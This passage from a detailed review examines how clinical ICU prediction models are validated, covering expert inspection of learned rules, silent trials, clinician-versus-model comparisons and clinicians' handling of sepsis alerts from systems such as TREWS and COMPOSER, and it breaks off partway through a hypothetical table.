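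If clinicians can remove functions they consider wrong or unreadable with almost no loss of accuracy, a hospital has little reason to keep those functions. The final model also performed about as well as a gradient boosting machine, an unreadable model that used all 1,423 features and reached a PR-AUC of 0.123 and an AUROC of 0.665. Neither model predicts readmission well. At a threshold that catches half of the readmissions, only about 11% of the patients the inspected model flags are readmitted.

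The researchers also retrained the model on MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the MIMIC database, and tested it there. PR-AUC rose to 0.221 and AUROC to 0.760, which they attribute mainly to better data. The test shows that the chosen variables and the method work elsewhere, but not whether the curves that the Münster doctors approved would hold in another hospital, because retraining had replaced those curves.

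### Asking 25 clinicians about 46 rules

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, asked clinicians for their own estimates instead of asking them to approve the model's. Every four hours, the model estimated whether a child on a ventilator would be successfully extubated 12 hours later, with no reintubation within 48 hours. The researchers worked with two paediatric intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, and used data from 1,436 periods on a ventilator. They trained the model on 80% of the periods from the first unit, then tested it on the remaining 20% and, as an external test, on those from the second unit.

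The starting point was RuleFit, a method that turns decision trees into a short list of rules. It first trains many shallow trees, each of which splits patients by a few questions. It then writes every path through a tree as a rule that is true or false for a patient, such as "younger than 10 years and breathing rate below 30". Finally, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero selects the rules that add something to the prediction. In San Francisco, this step kept 46 of 96 rules.

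The researchers then surveyed 25 clinicians from the units: 12 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists), seven fellows (doctors training in the specialty), four nurses and two respiratory therapists. For each rule, the survey showed typical values for the children who matched it and for all children in the training data. The clinicians rated on a five-point scale whether the matching children had a higher or lower chance of successful extubation 12 hours later. The survey took a median of 19.9 minutes, less than half a minute per rule.

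In expert-augmented machine learning, the developers use such ratings to weaken or remove the rules on which experts and model disagree most. Digitale and colleagues ranked the 46 rules twice, from the lowest chance of success (1) to the highest (46). One ranking used the share of successes in the training data and the other used the average expert rating. They then calculated a score for each rule:

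disagreement = (model rank − expert rank) / standard deviation of the expert ratings

The division gives more weight to disagreements between the rankings when the experts nearly agreed with each other. For one rule about oxygen, the two rankings were only nine places apart, but the experts' ratings hardly varied (standard deviation 0.29), so the score was 31. For another rule, the gap was 22 places, but the ratings varied much more (standard deviation 1.06), so the score was about −21.

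Rule 45 had by far the most extreme score. It covered children who had typically been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data were successfully extubated in the time allowed, so the model gave the rule a rank of 1. The experts gave it a rank of 43, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so its score is (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65.

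Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts misread this rule as describing children who were ready to come off the ventilator after 12 hours. Such children probably have healthy lungs and a good chance of success. The rule actually described children who were merely on a ventilator at that point, and most of them stayed on it for days. The model's estimate of zero was much too low. Among children who matched the rule, 20% succeeded in the first unit's test data and 40% in the second unit, but this does not prove that the experts were right to put these children near the top.

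The researchers used the scores in two ways. In the "soft" version, they kept every rule but reduced its weight more when the disagreement was larger. In the "hard" version, they dropped the rules with the most extreme scores and recalculated the remaining weights.

| Version | AUROC, first unit | AUROC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original RuleFit model | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
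| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The slight loss in the first unit is expected, because the original model's weights were already the best for that unit's patients. The gain in the second unit matters more, since the aim is a model that works in places it was not trained on. Dropping three rules raised AUROC there by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013). Digitale and colleagues think the difference is unlikely to matter clinically.

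Most of the gain came from dropping Rule 45 alone, which raised the AUROC in the second unit by 0.006. If the researchers are right that the experts misread this rule, the largest improvement came from a mistake that happened to remove a bad rule. The researchers also calculated the weights differently for the edited versions than for the original, and the comparison does not include a version with the new weighting and all 46 rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from the weighting rather than the experts' choices. Dropping a few rules at random would have been another useful check.

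Digitale and colleagues also had no separate dataset for choosing how many rules to drop. They could report several versions but could not fairly choose the best one, because picking the version that scores highest on the test data overstates its performance. All the edited versions scored above the original in the second unit, so the direction of the effect does not depend on this choice. However, both units belong to the same academic medical centre, and a hospital with different practices would be a harder test.

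*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study that used the same method and reported a similar pattern. In that study, human ratings of learned rules improved predictions on outside data, but not on the original test set. Digitale and colleagues add that the ratings exposed a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, a factor that distorts the apparent effect of another. They found no such major fault in their own data.

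### Five rules in Leiden

A smaller model would be much quicker to inspect. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists and doctors in Leiden, the Netherlands, presents a model of readmission within seven days with only five rules. They trained and tested it on 12,172 adult admissions between 2011 and 2020, about 7% of which led to readmission.

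| Rule | Readmitted | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1 seconds, and mean urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Mean white cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least 6 potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
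| At least 2 platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of the above | 5.9% | 3,220 |

Many rule-based models apply their rules in a fixed order, so a reader can't understand the tenth rule without checking that the first nine don't apply. The Leiden rules have no order. If a patient matches two of them, the model pools all past patients who matched either rule and uses the share of that pool who returned to intensive care. A clinician can therefore read, question or replace one rule without working through the others.

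The simpler model performed less well, with an AUROC of 0.705 against 0.752 for XGBoost, a widely used model that people cannot read directly. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller.

Yang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, describes a clinical expert from the hospital reviewing the same five rules. The expert could ask for a rule to be removed by naming a variable that made no clinical sense. Software then deleted the rule and searched the data for a new one without that variable. To prevent arbitrary edits, Yang did not let the expert rewrite rules by hand.

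The expert rejected two rules. The first was the low-risk rule for surgical patients, where the expert objected to the condition on the number of platelet tests. The software replaced this condition with at least two white cell tests and left the rest of the rule unchanged. The risk stayed at 1.9%, and the model's AUROC went from 0.705 to 0.706. But both versions depend on how often staff took blood, so if the expert objected to using test counts at all, the replacement did not fix the problem.

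The second objection was to the rule about a high white cell count. The software replaced it with a rule for patients with no recent measurement of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the AUROC was 0.704 after this change. The AUROC does not show how much the two rules differ. The old rule picked out 464 people with a 16.2% risk of readmission, while the new one picked out 839 people with a 3.0% risk. The change therefore replaced a sign of high risk with a sign of low risk, which is less help to a doctor looking for patients who should stay longer. Doctors also tend not to order the test for patients who seem well, so the new rule may partly reflect their existing judgement. Yang reports no second round in which the expert judged the replacement rules.

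Yang and colleagues include both original rules in their published paper and explain the white cell rule by noting that a high count may indicate severe inflammation or infection. In August 2026 the Dutch trade publication ICT&health used this rule to show how the model could help. Siri van der Meijden, a clinical technologist at the hospital and one of the paper's authors, explained there that such a signal could lead a doctor to investigate further or keep the patient longer. One specialist therefore saw no clinical relevance in a variable that another considered an early sign of infection. This kind of disagreement also affects labels.

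The article also overstates the rule. It describes a sharp rise in white cells and a readmission rate more than three times the average. The published rule applies to patients with a high average white cell count, rising or not, and their readmission rate of 16.2% is about 2.4 times the overall rate.

Leiden University's *Doctors need an AI model they can understand* (2026) says the model is proving to work. So far this can only refer to its performance on past records, since ICT&health reports that the model is not yet in clinical use. Yang and colleagues also state that they have not studied whether clinicians accept the rules.

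### Can reviewers judge a risk curve reliably?

The Münster team's notes on its own difficulties are the best evidence on how inspection goes wrong. The reviewers tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. This is hard to avoid, since the knowledge a doctor needs to explain the asthma rule is also enough to invent a plausible reason for a random bump. The inspected model has such a bump, a peak in risk at age 60 that nobody could explain. The doctors' account of the asthma rule was also a guess at first, but someone can check it in the records by looking at how quickly patients with asthma reached intensive care. Reviewers could write down a similar check for every explanation they use to keep or remove a function.

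Asking clinicians for their opinion before showing them the model's answer also helps. The San Francisco clinicians rated each group of children themselves, so they did not have to defend or explain a curve. But the survey gave them only summary values and less than half a minute per rule, and brief descriptions can easily mislead, as with Rule 45. A discussion like the one in Münster would have let them ask what "12 hours" meant.

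A second difficulty in Münster was that the team relied more on the model when a function was hard to read. They found it harder to justify removing such a function and were inclined to assume that the algorithm had found something useful. This defeats the purpose of inspection, because the functions people understand least get the least scrutiny. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose the features before training. Doctors are used to considering a patient's latest sodium level, but not the spread of carbon dioxide readings over a day. They also find it unnatural to consider one measurement in isolation, so familiar features would only partly solve the problem.

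The team had no firm rule for removing functions. Most functions had at least a trace of one of the four problems, and whether a problem was serious enough to justify removal was a matter of opinion. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other reviewers would have made different choices. They did not test this, although a second team could have reviewed the same 85 functions in another four hours, and the agreement between the teams could have been reported as a kappa. The researchers propose tying the rules for removal to a specific use of the model, which fits Caruana's point that the same pattern can be right for one purpose and wrong for another.

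Using more reviewers reduces the influence of any one opinion, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken belief they all share. The San Francisco formula makes this worse because it penalises a rule most heavily when the experts agree. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think their experts may have given too much weight to time on the ventilator. They repeated the analysis with the attending physicians alone and got similar results, but these doctors made up almost half of the original group and had much the same training as the fellows. Data from another hospital are a better check, since a shared mistake should reduce accuracy there.

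Using more reviewers also takes more time. The San Francisco survey took each of the 25 clinicians about 20 minutes, or roughly eight hours in total. The three reviewers in Münster spent 12 hours between them. Larger models would take longer. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026) describes an intensive care warning system that began with 3,198 rules. Software cut these to 389 before experts helped to select among them. At the San Francisco pace, rating 389 rules would take each clinician nearly three hours, and at the Münster pace a team would need about 19 hours.

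Developers therefore let software shorten the list first. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that this automatic selection may have removed important confounders from their model before reviewers could notice them. The pneumonia researchers also missed some patterns. Their rule-based program revealed the problem with asthma but learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and Caruana believes that the neural network had learned those patterns too. The researchers found them only two decades later, when they trained a different readable model on the same patients.

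## Comparing a model with clinicians before it influences care

Hospitals can test a model through silent running, in which it runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from the treating team. This can show how well the model predicts for current patients and whether it detects anything the staff would miss, whereas inspection shows only what it learned from past patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call silent running a silent trial and list other names, including silent evaluation and shadow trial.

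In the simplest design, researchers compare the model's hidden predictions with what later happened to the patients. This shows whether the model is accurate on the unit's own data, but an accurate model may still add nothing to what the staff already know.

Researchers can also ask clinicians to predict outcomes for the same patients as the model, without seeing its predictions. They can then compare the accuracy of the two and find the patients whose outcomes only the clinicians or only the model predicted correctly. This comparison doesn't test whether clinicians would do better with the model, because they may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

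In a third design, clinicians read and rate the model's output. This is often the only option for generated text, such as a treatment plan, that has no single outcome to score it against. But a rating measures whether the output seems right to a clinician, and a prediction that seems reasonable can still turn out to be wrong.

### Running a silent trial

To test the hypothetical model that predicts sepsis within six hours, the team first freezes the model, the alert threshold and the definition of sepsis, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. It then connects the model to the unit's live data. *Limitations of SpO2 / FiO2-ratio for classification and monitoring* (2025) reports that ICU Cockpit, a platform at the University Hospital Zurich, has collected vital signs, ventilator measurements, laboratory results and clinical annotations from more than 2,400 patients since 2016,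 at up to 200 readings a second. That study analysed stored data, but a silent trial could use the same kind of platform.

Live data can expose faults that tests on a research database miss. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 8:40. If the database files the result under 8:00, a test on past records lets the model use it 40 minutes before anyone at the bedside could have seen it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a cardiology review, recommends checking during the silent phase for delays, missing data and patients of a kind the model does not support. It also recommends checking calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20% of them develop it.

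The software stores each prediction with the time it was made. After the six hours have passed, doctors who cannot see the predictions decide whether each patient developed sepsis. They should also review a random sample of patients without an alert.

Comparing a model with clinicians takes time, because a unit that admits 100 patients a month, of whom 5% develop sepsis, needs ten months to collect 50 cases. *The silent trial* (2022), which tested a model for kidney ultrasound images, therefore lists having enough patients among its practical requirements. It also recommends regular meetings between clinicians and researchers, and a clinical expert who can secure funding and argue for the tool.

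Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and large differences in what they measured. Some trials reported figures with little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in its clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also found that methods vary and are not standardized. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a model passed its silent trial unless they also know the outcome, the threshold and the checks on the data.

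### Physicians and a kidney model in Leuven

The most informative comparison in intensive care is *Machine learning versus physicians’ prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019). It tested the AKIpredictor, a set of machine learning models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Over two months in 2018, 43 physicians (24 junior and 19 senior) in five adult units in Leuven, Belgium, completed questionnaires about their own patients. They estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a patient would develop moderate or severe kidney injury during the first week. They did not see the model's predictions, which the researchers calculated afterwards.

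Of the 252 patients in the study, 30 developed the condition. The table covers the patients for whom both sides made a prediction.

| Time of prediction | Patients | Physicians' AUROC | AKIpredictor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 120 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| First morning | 187 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| After 24 hours | 89 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The physicians scored higher each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The physicians also had more information, since they could examine the patient and talk to colleagues, while the model used a short list of routine values, such as blood glucose and suspected sepsis on admission. They could answer up to three hours after the time of the model's prediction, and on the first morning they answered an average of 140 minutes after it. The definition of the outcome also put the model at a disadvantage, because its developers had trained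 it on kidney injury defined by a blood test, and the study also counted low urine output.

Senior physicians made better predictions than juniors on the first morning (AUROC 0.92 versus 0.87). The result for "physicians" as a group therefore depends on who fills in the questionnaire, and a model that matches the juniors may be of little use to senior physicians.

The physicians' weakness was calibration. They ranked patients well but overestimated the risk. When they answered a yes-or-no question on the first morning, only 31% of the patients for whom they said "yes" developed kidney injury. Flechet and colleagues measured the consequences with net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of cases caught:

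net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

The weight w equals t / (1 − t), where t is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each real case, so w is one-ninth. Suppose a sepsis model gives 40 correct alerts and 160 false ones among 1,000 patients. The net benefit is (40 − 160/9) / 1,000, or about 0.022. For a doctor who acts at a 20% risk, w is one-quarter and the same alerts have a net benefit of zero.

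On admission, deciding whom to treat from the physicians' estimates was better than treating everyone or no one at risk thresholds up to 26%, while the model's estimates were better up to 74%. High thresholds suit treatments with serious side effects, but current measures to prevent kidney injury, such as supporting the circulation and avoiding drugs that damage the kidneys, do little harm to patients who don't need them. The model's advantage at high thresholds would therefore matter most in a trial of a new and possibly toxic drug. The estimates are uncertain because at most 17 patients in the first-morning comparison can have developed the condition.

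Flechet and colleagues then combined the two sets of predictions. The combination ranked patients no better than the physicians alone, but it was better calibrated. In this study, the model helped more by correcting estimates that were too high or too low than by finding patients the physicians had missed.

The Leuven questionnaires went only to physicians. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (2023) compared a model with both physicians and nurses to learn how the model's predictions complement those of each group. The study took place in general internal medicine at a teaching hospital rather than in intensive care.

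### Twenty cases on paper

In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians the same information as their model. The model combines a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) with 801 values from vital signs, blood tests and other records. The researchers trained and tested it to predict 33 outcomes in adult patients from the MIMIC-IV database.

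The researchers sent 20 randomly chosen test cases to four clinicians with intensive care experience. Each case was a PDF with the ECG and all the other values. The clinicians answered four yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient would die during the hospital stay, and whether, in the next 24 hours, the patient's kidneys would fail to work properly, the patient would be on a ventilator through a breathing tube, and staff would give vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinicians then saw the model's probabilities for the same cases and could revise their answers.

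A model that outputs probabilities has a different sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly clears) at every threshold, and plotting these pairs gives a curve. A clinician who answers yes or no has only one pair, plotted as a single point. If the point lies above the curve, the clinician did better than the model could at any comparable threshold. Four clinicians and four questions give 16 points. The researchers also tested two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the values without the ECG, which adds eight points.

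| Who predicted | Better than the model | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Clinicians with the model's probabilities | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Language models alone | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Language models with the model's probabilities | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers also report the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The index rose by an average of 12% for the clinicians after they saw the probabilities, and by 16% for the language models.

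These results are encouraging but uncertain. About 15% of the patients in the full dataset died in hospital, so a random set of 20 would contain about three deaths. Correctly predicting one more of those three deaths would raise a clinician's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. López Alcaraz and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm that clinicians with the model can outperform the model alone.

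The improvement could also have come from seeing the same cases twice, since some clinicians might have corrected their answers on a second reading without any help. A control group that reread the cases without the probabilities would have separated the two effects. An average gain also does not show how clinicians respond when a probability is badly wrong, which other experiments have tested with deliberately false advice.

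Another problem is that the PDF gave clinicians the same information as the model, but not what they would have at the bedside. The researchers left out the patient's current drugs to keep the model simple, and they acknowledge that an intensive care clinician would normally consider these drugs. The omission matters most for the question about vasopressors, because a doctor at the bedside can see that noradrenaline is already running and that the dose is falling. The model could learn from tens of thousands of past cases how to guess this from other values, but doctors rarely have to make that guess.

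The format also favours the model. It is a list of 801 values, which for many measurements include the minimum, the maximum, the first and last readings and the time since the last one. A computer can process such a list easily, but doctors are used to seeing a trend on a chart, examining the patient and asking the nurse what happened overnight.

Two of the four questions also asked the clinicians to predict other doctors' decisions. Staff decide when to connect a patient to a ventilator or start a vasopressor, and López Alcaraz and colleagues note that their preferences differ. A clinician could judge the patient correctly and still get the answer wrong because the doctors in Boston, where the MIMIC data come from, acted earlier or later than she would have.

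The Leuven physicians, who were treating real patients, did at least as well as a model that had less data than they did. The clinicians reading PDFs mostly did worse than the model in their study. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the clinicians' information alone, but the PDF study cannot show that the model would outperform doctors at the bedside.

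### Recorded discharges as the doctors' answer

Researchers can compare a model with doctors without questionnaires by treating the doctors' decisions as predictions. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, trained a model on 17,852 admissions to a medical intensive care unit. Every hour, it predicted whether a patient could leave without dying or returning to the unit within 72 hours. They compared its predictions with the doctors' recorded decisions.

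The doctors and the model agreed on 84.5% of patients. Some agreement was expected because the model had been trained on doctors' discharge decisions. The disagreements are more informative. Patients whom doctors discharged although the model rated them as not ready had 2.32 times the risk of death or readmission within 72 hours (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The model may have detected a risk that the doctors overlooked, or the doctors may have known about the risk and accepted it, for example because a sicker patient needed the bed. Discharge records do not show which explanation is right, because they do not include the doctor's estimate of the risk.

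The model also rated patients as ready to leave intensive care five to nine hours before they did, depending on the threshold. This does not prove they could have left earlier, because we don't know how they would have fared on a ward during those hours.

The model's probabilities also need checking. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.85 in a later group of 509, but its reported Brier score was 0.254. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25, so the model's probabilities were no better by this measure.

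### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A model that predicts organ failure is meant to help staff prevent it, which makes its predictions hard to score. For example, the model in *Early prediction of respiratory failure in the intensive care unit* (Hüser, Faltys and colleagues, 2021) gives clinicians up to eight hours' warning so that they can reassess the patient and adjust treatment.

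Suppose a doctor thinks at 10:00 that her patient's circulation will collapse by the evening. A silent model, whose output she cannot see, gives the same patient a 70% risk. She gives fluids and starts noradrenaline, and the collapse does not happen. A simple analysis counts a false positive against both the doctor and the model, although both may have been right that the patient would collapse without treatment.

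Running the model silently does not solve this problem. Hiding its output stops it from changing care, but the doctor still acts on her own predictions, which can put her at an unfair disadvantage in the comparison. In an invented example, 60 patients would collapse without extra treatment. The doctor and the model each predict 40 of these collapses, including 20 that both predict. The doctor treats every patient she expects to collapse, and the treatment works in half of them.

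| Who foresaw the collapse | Would collapse without extra treatment | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor only | 20 | 10 |
| Doctor and model | 20 | 10 |
| Model only | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The doctor and the model both have a true sensitivity of 67%, but in the record the doctor predicted 20 of the 40 collapses (50%) and the model predicted 30 (75%). Treatment prevented some of the collapses that the doctor had correctly predicted, so those predictions were not counted as correct. The model's warnings were hidden, so patients whom only the model flagged received no extra treatment, and all of its correct predictions for them were counted.

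*A study on intensive care early event prediction* (Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, 2025) compared how well intensive care clinicians and previously published models predicted imminent circulatory and respiratory failure. Its abstract reports "notable gains" for the models over clinicians in early results, but gives no scores or number of clinicians. To interpret the gains, a reader would need to know whether the clinicians were treating the patients they made predictions about. Clinicians who predict from past records cannot prevent the failures they predict, so the problem in the table would not arise, but they would also lack information available at the bedside.

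Asking clinicians for their predictions can itself change care. Flechet and colleagues suggest that their questionnaires may have made physicians think more about the kidneys and so prevented some injuries.

Counting treatment as part of the outcome creates the opposite error. If starting noradrenaline counts as circulatory failure, a doctor who predicts failure and then starts it makes her prediction come true, whether or not the patient needed the drug. *The silent trial* has a related weakness because it defined an obstructed kidney by whether the patient had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes.

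Researchers can reduce the problem by recording what treatment followed each prediction and asking independent doctors whether the patient would probably have deteriorated without it. This is better than counting every such case as a false alarm, but it replaces an observed outcome with an opinion. In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to decide which individual warnings were right. They show the model's output to some patients' clinicians and not to others', then compare how the two groups of patients fare. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should think of a model from the start as an intervention that ought to improve patients' outcomes. It recommends silent trials as a safe step before an expensive randomised trial.

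### Rating generated text

Researchers can score a language model's yes-or-no answers against outcomes, as López Alcaraz and colleagues did. A page of advice about a patient in shock is harder to assess. Common automatic measures compare the advice's wording with a reference text, so they score "start noradrenaline" and "stop noradrenaline" as very similar. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists qualities to judge.

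| Domain | What to judge |
|---|---|
| Integration | Whether the text combines clear goals, the patient's situation and the evidence |
| Mastery | Whether the reasoning is sound, ethical and open about uncertainty |
| Precision | Whether the content is accurate, current, specific and unbiased |
| Applicability | Whether staff could carry out the advice for this patient in this setting |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it covers the whole case, including benefits, risks and the patient's perspective |
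| Timeliness | Whether it puts urgent steps first and says when to act and reassess |

Scoring each domain separately can distinguish faults that a single overall score would hide. For example, advice for a patient with septic shock might be accurate in its choice of antibiotic but fail on timeliness because it recommends waiting for a scan before giving the drug.

Fifty-eight experts from 12 countries and regions reviewed the framework, and 42 of them voted on it in December 2025. Each item needed at least 30 of the 42 to call it necessary. The researchers express the votes as a content validity ratio:

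content validity ratio = (votes for "necessary" − half the voters) / half the voters

Thirty votes give (30 − 21) / 21, or about 0.43. All six domains passed, as did 21 of the 24 more detailed items within them. Accuracy received every vote. The panel dropped the other three items, "alternative options", "mechanistic understanding" and "next-step planning", which was one vote short.

The vote shows that these experts consider the items important, but not that two doctors would give the same text the same score. Testing that would require doctors to rate real examples independently. The panel was also less varied than the number of countries suggests. Of the 42 voters, 25 were from Taiwan, and only three intensive care nurses took part in the wider review.

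Generated text can also contain another model's errors. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a predicted risk of death for intensive care patients, with figures showing how much each input had raised or lowered that risk. The predictions came from a separate model with an AUROC of 0.829, so some would have been misleading. GPT-4o could explain a misleading prediction clearly and faithfully, and a clinician who read only the text could not notice the error. Raters therefore need the patient's record beside the text.

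## Confirming or dismissing alerts during care

Once a hospital shows a model's alerts to the treating team, staff can confirm or dismiss them, and the hospital can store the answers. An alert with no recorded answer counts as a non-response. The clinician may never have seen it, may have been too busy to answer, or may have examined and treated the patient without recording an answer.

Researchers have to count confirmations, dismissals and non-responses separately because the confirmation rate depends on how non-responses are treated. Suppose clinicians answer 13 of 100 alerts and confirm ten. The confirmation rate is 77% if the 87 unanswered alerts are left out, but only 10% if they are all counted as wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely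 used commercial product.

Much of the evidence on answered alerts comes from emergency departments and wards, where three sepsis systems each had a different person answer the alerts.

### TREWS: the treating clinician answers

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning model developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) explains that, after feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works in the emergency departments and the medical and surgical units of five hospitals.

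The alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list, without interrupting other work. A doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can click on it to see what prompted the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The page also includes an optional question about whether the clinician believes the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on if the patient shows signs of a new or worsening infection or an altered mental state. If the clinician disagrees with the model, the clinician's answer stands, and Henry and colleagues describe no second reviewer.

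Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591. The researchers later searched the records for signs of infection and organ dysfunction and identified 9,805 encounters with sepsis. TREWS had flagged 82% of these.

| Clinicians' answer | Sepsis found later in the record | No sepsis found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
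| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| No answer | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Clinicians answered 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they answered. But almost half of the confirmed alerts were for patients in whom the later search found no sepsis. Among the answered alerts, the kappa between the clinicians and the search was about 0.40. Neither can serve as a gold standard, because clinicians often answer before the test results are back and the search relies partly on orders that show somebody suspected an infection. A clinician who confirms an alert is more likely to place those orders, so the two are not independent and the real agreement may be lower.

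The table also shows that non-response is not random. Clinicians left 5% of alerts unanswered when the record showed sepsis and 12% when it did not. Some clinicians may have looked at the patient, seen nothing worrying and moved on, in effect dismissing the alert without recording it.

Clinicians answered 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, but they answered 5,261 alerts after more than three hours. By then the diagnosis may have been clear without the model, so a late confirmation is weaker evidence that the alert helped.

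### Sepsis Watch: a dedicated nurse calls the doctor

Mark Sendak and colleagues introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model, in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital. According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the software updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether anyone meets the criteria for sepsis. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk. A dedicated nurse reviews these patients and calls the doctor, who remains responsible for treatment.

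A phone call is harder to ignore than an icon, and it lets the nurse and doctor settle a disagreement as they talk. For validation, however, the hospital needs to record the nurse's opinion before the call and the doctor's afterwards. If it stores only the final decision, reviewers can't distinguish an alert that both thought was wrong from one where the doctor talked the nurse out of a justified concern.

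The review credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with sepsis treatment standards, but its figures (62% for antibiotics within three hours and 90% for blood cultures) are from before the system was introduced. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that they knew of no published results on how Sepsis Watch affected patients.

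### COMPOSER: the bedside nurse answers and may escalate

Boussina and colleagues tested their own deep learning model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, it estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) that the model labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data are too unlike its training data.

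When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose risk is above the threshold, an alert shows the main reasons. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately, in which case she can message the doctor from the same window. If she closes the chart without choosing an answer, the system records no acknowledgement. The hospital sent the alerts to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time.

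Nurses using COMPOSER chose to notify the doctor in about 55% of cases and left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered. The 55% can't be compared with the 38% of answered TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed, because deciding that a doctor should look at the patient is a lower bar than believing the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides what happens next, but the recorded answers don't include the doctor's verdict. If the nurse suspects no infection, the alert doesn't go to the doctor, who then has no chance to disagree.

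The answer "treatment or tests under way" is useful because it helps distinguish alerts that were only correct from those that also gave staff new information. In TREWS, clinicians record only whether the patient has sepsis, so a doctor who had given antibiotics an hour earlier would also confirm the alert.

### Do patients do better when clinicians confirm quickly?

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied outcomes after five hospitals introduced TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for patients' presentation and severity of illness. The comparison group included patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, although the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes it as "unaddressed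 alerts". The study did not assign patients to prompt or late responses, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial.

Patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly may differ from the rest. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients with sepsis have an alert. Half have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half have sepsis that is hard to recognise, and 18% die. How clinicians respond to the alerts does not affect survival.

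| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
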